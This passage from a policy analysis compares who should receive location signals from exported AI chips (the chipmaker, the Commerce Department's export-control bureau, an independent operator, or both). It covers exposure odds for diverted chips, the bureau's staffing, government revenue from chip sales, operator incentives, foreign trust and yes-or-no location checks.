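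If Nvidia and BIS receive the same warning, it goes unanswered only if both ignore it. Nvidia can supply the repair record, and BIS can check whether the record is older than the alert. A false alarm takes up both recipients' time, and the neocloud may have to answer two sets of questions, but the record should clear the alarm sooner. Each recipient may assume the other is dealing with the problem, so the rules should name one of them to act first.

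BIS can trust the copies only if nobody at Nvidia can alter the signal before it arrives. An employee who controlled the Taipei server could change a reading of 8 milliseconds to 80, which would place the chip only within 12,000 kilometers of Taipei, so BIS would learn almost nothing about its location. Someone other than the chipmaker should therefore run at least some of the servers.

### How the recipient changes the chance of exposure

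In the earlier reporting model, a seller that knew of a diversion would report it once the chance of exposure passed 26.25 percent. The model assumed a $300 million penalty for knowingly staying silent, which current law seldom provides. Suppose also that trade records, journalists or informants expose a tenth of diversions. For example, AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report on more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, that smugglers sent to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

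If the signal goes only to the chipmaker, the chance of exposure stays at 10 percent and the seller does better to keep quiet. If BIS also gets a copy and acts on 30 percent of the signals that point to real diversion, the chance of exposure rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37 percent, and the seller does better to report. Acting on about 18 percent would be enough. BIS does not need to investigate every signal, as long as the chipmaker cannot predict which ones it will investigate.

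A chipmaker might leave its own copy unread, but BIS can treat willful avoidance of facts as knowledge, and the dated copy would prove that the chipmaker had received the warning. This makes it harder for the chipmaker to claim ignorance, which matters because not looking was the cheapest choice in the original model.

If BIS alone received the signal, exposure would also be 37 percent, but the chipmaker would have no warning to report. An independent operator could filter out repairs, leaving BIS fewer cases to review. If the operator forwarded 90 percent of the real diversions and BIS acted on half of those, exposure would be just over 50 percent. These shares are invented, and an operator that was careless or under pressure would forward fewer real diversions.

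### What BIS can handle

BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Aarne and Grunewald. The bureau carries out about 1,500 end-user checks a year across all controlled products, while the auditors' plan would require 840 inspections a year for every million AI chips. A Commerce Department audit found that regulators did not consistently verify where controlled exports to China ended up, according to Salehi (2026), in *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight*.

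Location signals would add to this work. In a fleet of a million chips, ordinary faults would stop about 4,500 a year from sending signals, three times the number of checks that BIS now makes. Visiting every one of those chips would swamp the bureau with useless reports, like those banks file when they fear a fine. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS also has to read license applications for five more countries (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

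BIS may get more money. The White House requested $313 million for the agency in fiscal 2026, according to IAPS, and $450 million for fiscal 2027, an increase of 44 percent, though Congress may provide less. Running the landmark servers would cost between 0.6 and 2.8 percent of the $450 million, so BIS could afford the equipment. It would be harder to find people who can tell a repair from a diversion and to send some of them to Malaysia.

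Outside auditors would need supervision too, but much less of it. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three BIS employees could set up their auditor program in two to five months and that six to 14 could run it. BIS has done similar work in approving trusted foreign data centers and reading their regular reports. In the near future, it could therefore more realistically run an auditor program than do all the inspections itself.

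### Government money from chip sales

The government may also have reasons to overlook a signal. Caro argues that the US government's 15 percent share of H20 sales to China gave it a financial stake in sales it was supposed to restrict. The later 25 percent share of H200 sales was harder to arrange because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The H200s therefore traveled from Taiwan to China through the United States, presumably so that the government could collect its share when they were imported.

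The rates are public, but the amounts paid are much less clear, and Caro reports no sum collected under either arrangement. Crawford (2026), in *Where Are the Chips Now?*, cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each received roughly 10,000.

If each chip sold for $30,000, the government's 25 percent share would be $7,500. If it had been paid only for 10,000 chips delivered to each of five Chinese companies, it would have collected $375 million. If it had also been paid for the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, the total would have been almost $4.9 billion. These are estimates of what the arrangement could have raised and don't establish what the Treasury received.

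This money should make the government keener to stop smuggling from Malaysia, because it earns nothing from a smuggled chip, and a Chinese company that can buy smuggled chips has less need of licensed ones. But the money could also make the government less keen to check licensed buyers in China. If a company was going to buy another 10,000 H200s, the government would lose $75 million if BIS discovered that the company was passing chips to a military supplier.

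The government is also a customer that depends on Nvidia. Caro notes that the Energy Department's largest AI supercomputer will use 100,000 Nvidia chips and that the administration wants to export complete packages of American AI technology. Officials who had promoted such a package abroad might be slow to announce that chips from it had gone missing. Many enforcement staff would gain nothing from the sales, but their superiors decide which cases get attention.

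### Who shaped the H200 conditions

Teter's testimony suggests that BIS and Nvidia have worked closely together on sales. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he said that around early 2026 Kessler, the head of BIS, sent him proposed national security conditions for H200 sales to China. To assist Kessler, Teter shared them with Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps with Tencent and Baidu. The companies sent back edits, which Teter combined into one position. At Kessler's request, he then presented it on a call with several US government agencies.

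In its heading, the committee goes further and claims that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions. Its summary does not show that the government adopted any of their edits. In a later release from the Select Committee on the CCP, the two chairmen described Nvidia as helping companies like Alibaba negotiate the terms.

This account comes only from Teter. Neither committee's release includes an explanation from Kessler or the Commerce Department, so Kessler's reasons are unclear. He may have wanted to find out whether buyers could comply, since conditions that no buyer would accept would have amounted to a ban. But officials can learn that through a public request for comments, which lets everyone see who asked for what. Here the seller gathered its customers' objections and gave them to the government privately.

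The official who handled these conditions also runs BIS, the bureau that would receive the location signals. Teter had also approached him about Megaspeed before Commerce paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request. A chipmaker could therefore still influence how BIS handles a signal. To guard against this, BIS could record every contact with a chipmaker about an open alert and give Commerce's inspector general access to the original signals.

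### What an independent operator wants

An independent operator would have its own interests, starting with keeping the mandate that created its job. GeoComply, for example, sells chip location checks to exporters, as advertised in its *Location verification for export controls*. In *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* (February 2026), ASF and GeoComply urged Congress to pass the Chip Security Act. A company may be right to support a law that would bring it business, but it should not decide how much checking that law requires.

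How BIS pays the operator would influence what the operator reports. A fee for each alert would reward false alarms, and a fee for each chip confirmed in place would reward careless confirmations. A flat annual fee for each chip would avoid both problems. Chipmakers could pay this fee into a pool, as long as they had no say in which operator received the money.

Someone must also be able to dismiss a bad operator. The operator would have reason to please chipmakers if they held that power, and it might avoid alerts that embarrassed the government if BIS could dismiss it at will. A fixed term of perhaps five years would help, with dismissal only for stated failures and a written explanation to Congress. The operator might still become lenient near the end of its term, so renewal should depend on measured performance.

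BIS could measure how well an operator reports misplaced chips by running a few of its own chips in places that did not match the operator's list. An operator that did not report them would have to explain why. BIS could also certify two operators and divide each large customer's chips between them at random. If one found far fewer missing chips than the other, BIS would know which operator to investigate. Using two operators would cost more than using one, but it would give BIS a replacement if one failed.

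Too much or too little legal liability could make the operator do its job badly. If customers could sue over every mistaken alert, the operator would wait for near certainty before reporting. With no liability, it might neglect security or leave data center addresses exposed. A reasonable rule would protect reports made in good faith but penalize the operator for hiding signals or losing data through negligence. The operator should also carry enough insurance to cover a serious breach, which could otherwise bankrupt a small contractor.

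### Trust abroad

CSIS questions whether global trust in American technology would survive built-in US enforcement features. Sending location signals directly to the US government would probably alarm foreign customers most. A foreign bank, for example, might let its supplier know where its chips are but object to a US agency having the same list.

Keeping the signals with Nvidia offers less protection than the bank might assume, because US investigators could ask for location records, just as they asked for Nvidia's Megaspeed sales records in 2025. Nvidia said in December 2025 that the data sent to its servers is "read only", meaning the servers cannot write anything back to the chip, Free Malaysia Today reported. That is a good answer to fears of sabotage, and it would still hold if a copy of the data went to BIS.

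Allied governments might trust an independent operator more if they helped choose it. Malaysia, for instance, could certify the operator jointly with BIS, host some landmark servers and receive alerts about chips on its territory. Malaysian customs officers could then stop a crate before it left for China, which BIS cannot do. But a government with a stake in a local neocloud might warn the company. In such cases, the agreement could let the operator alert BIS first and the local government a few days later.

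### Revealing only whether a chip is allowed

IAPS recommends location checks to verify that chips are not in restricted places, which requires only a yes or no, not an estimate of where each chip is. Suppose a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur passes every chip that replies within 12 milliseconds, which means the chip is at most 1,800 kilometers away. Sanya, on the Chinese island of Hainan, is almost 1,900 kilometers away, so a chip that passes cannot be there or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. The server could record the pass and delete the timing.

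The recipient would learn only that the chip was somewhere in a circle that includes Singapore, Bangkok and Jakarta. That protects the customer, but it would hide an unauthorized move from Malaysia to Thailand. Lowering the limit to 2 milliseconds would shrink the circle to 300 kilometers and exclude central Singapore, but many chips that were where they should be would fail the check because of slower connections. BIS would have to decide whether it wanted to detect moves across every border or mainly across China's.

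The list of intended locations is more sensitive than the pings because it could reveal who owns the chips and the addresses where they are kept. The operator could use a version with only a code for each chip and its permitted region. A separate body would hold the names and addresses and release an entry only when a check failed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also mentions proposed hardware with privacy features for location checks, but chips already in data centers would not have it.

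Once the timing data is deleted, nobody can recheck a chip that passed. An operator that had wrongly passed chips for a favored customer would also have destroyed the evidence. One compromise is to encrypt the timings and keep them for several years, with the operator and an inspector general each holding half of the key. They would have to work together to reopen an old case, so neither could browse customers' locations alone.

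### The four arrangements compared

The percentages in this table come from the invented example above.

| | Chipmaker only | Government only | Independent operator | Copies to chipmaker and government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can suppress the signal? | Any employee who handles the alert | An official, or a superior who sets priorities | The operator, or BIS after receiving the alert | Only both recipients together, if the chipmaker cannot alter the signal first |
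| Who might misread it? | The chipmaker, by accepting a customer's excuse too easily | BIS, which lacks repair records | The operator, until it gets the repair record | Either recipient, but each can correct the other |
| Who pays for a false alarm? | Mainly the chipmaker, in staff time | Mainly the customer, through delayed deliveries | The customer, and the operator if it is liable | Both recipients in staff time, and the customer if deliveries stop |
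| Chance of exposure if the chipmaker is silent | 10 percent | 37 percent | About 50 percent | 37 percent |
| Effect on the chipmaker | Silence is cheaper than reporting | It has no signal to report | It has no signal to report unless the operator shares it | Reporting is cheaper than silence |
| Likely trust abroad | Moderate, though US investigators can request the data | Lowest | Highest if allied governments help choose the operator | Low, unless BIS sees only failed checks |
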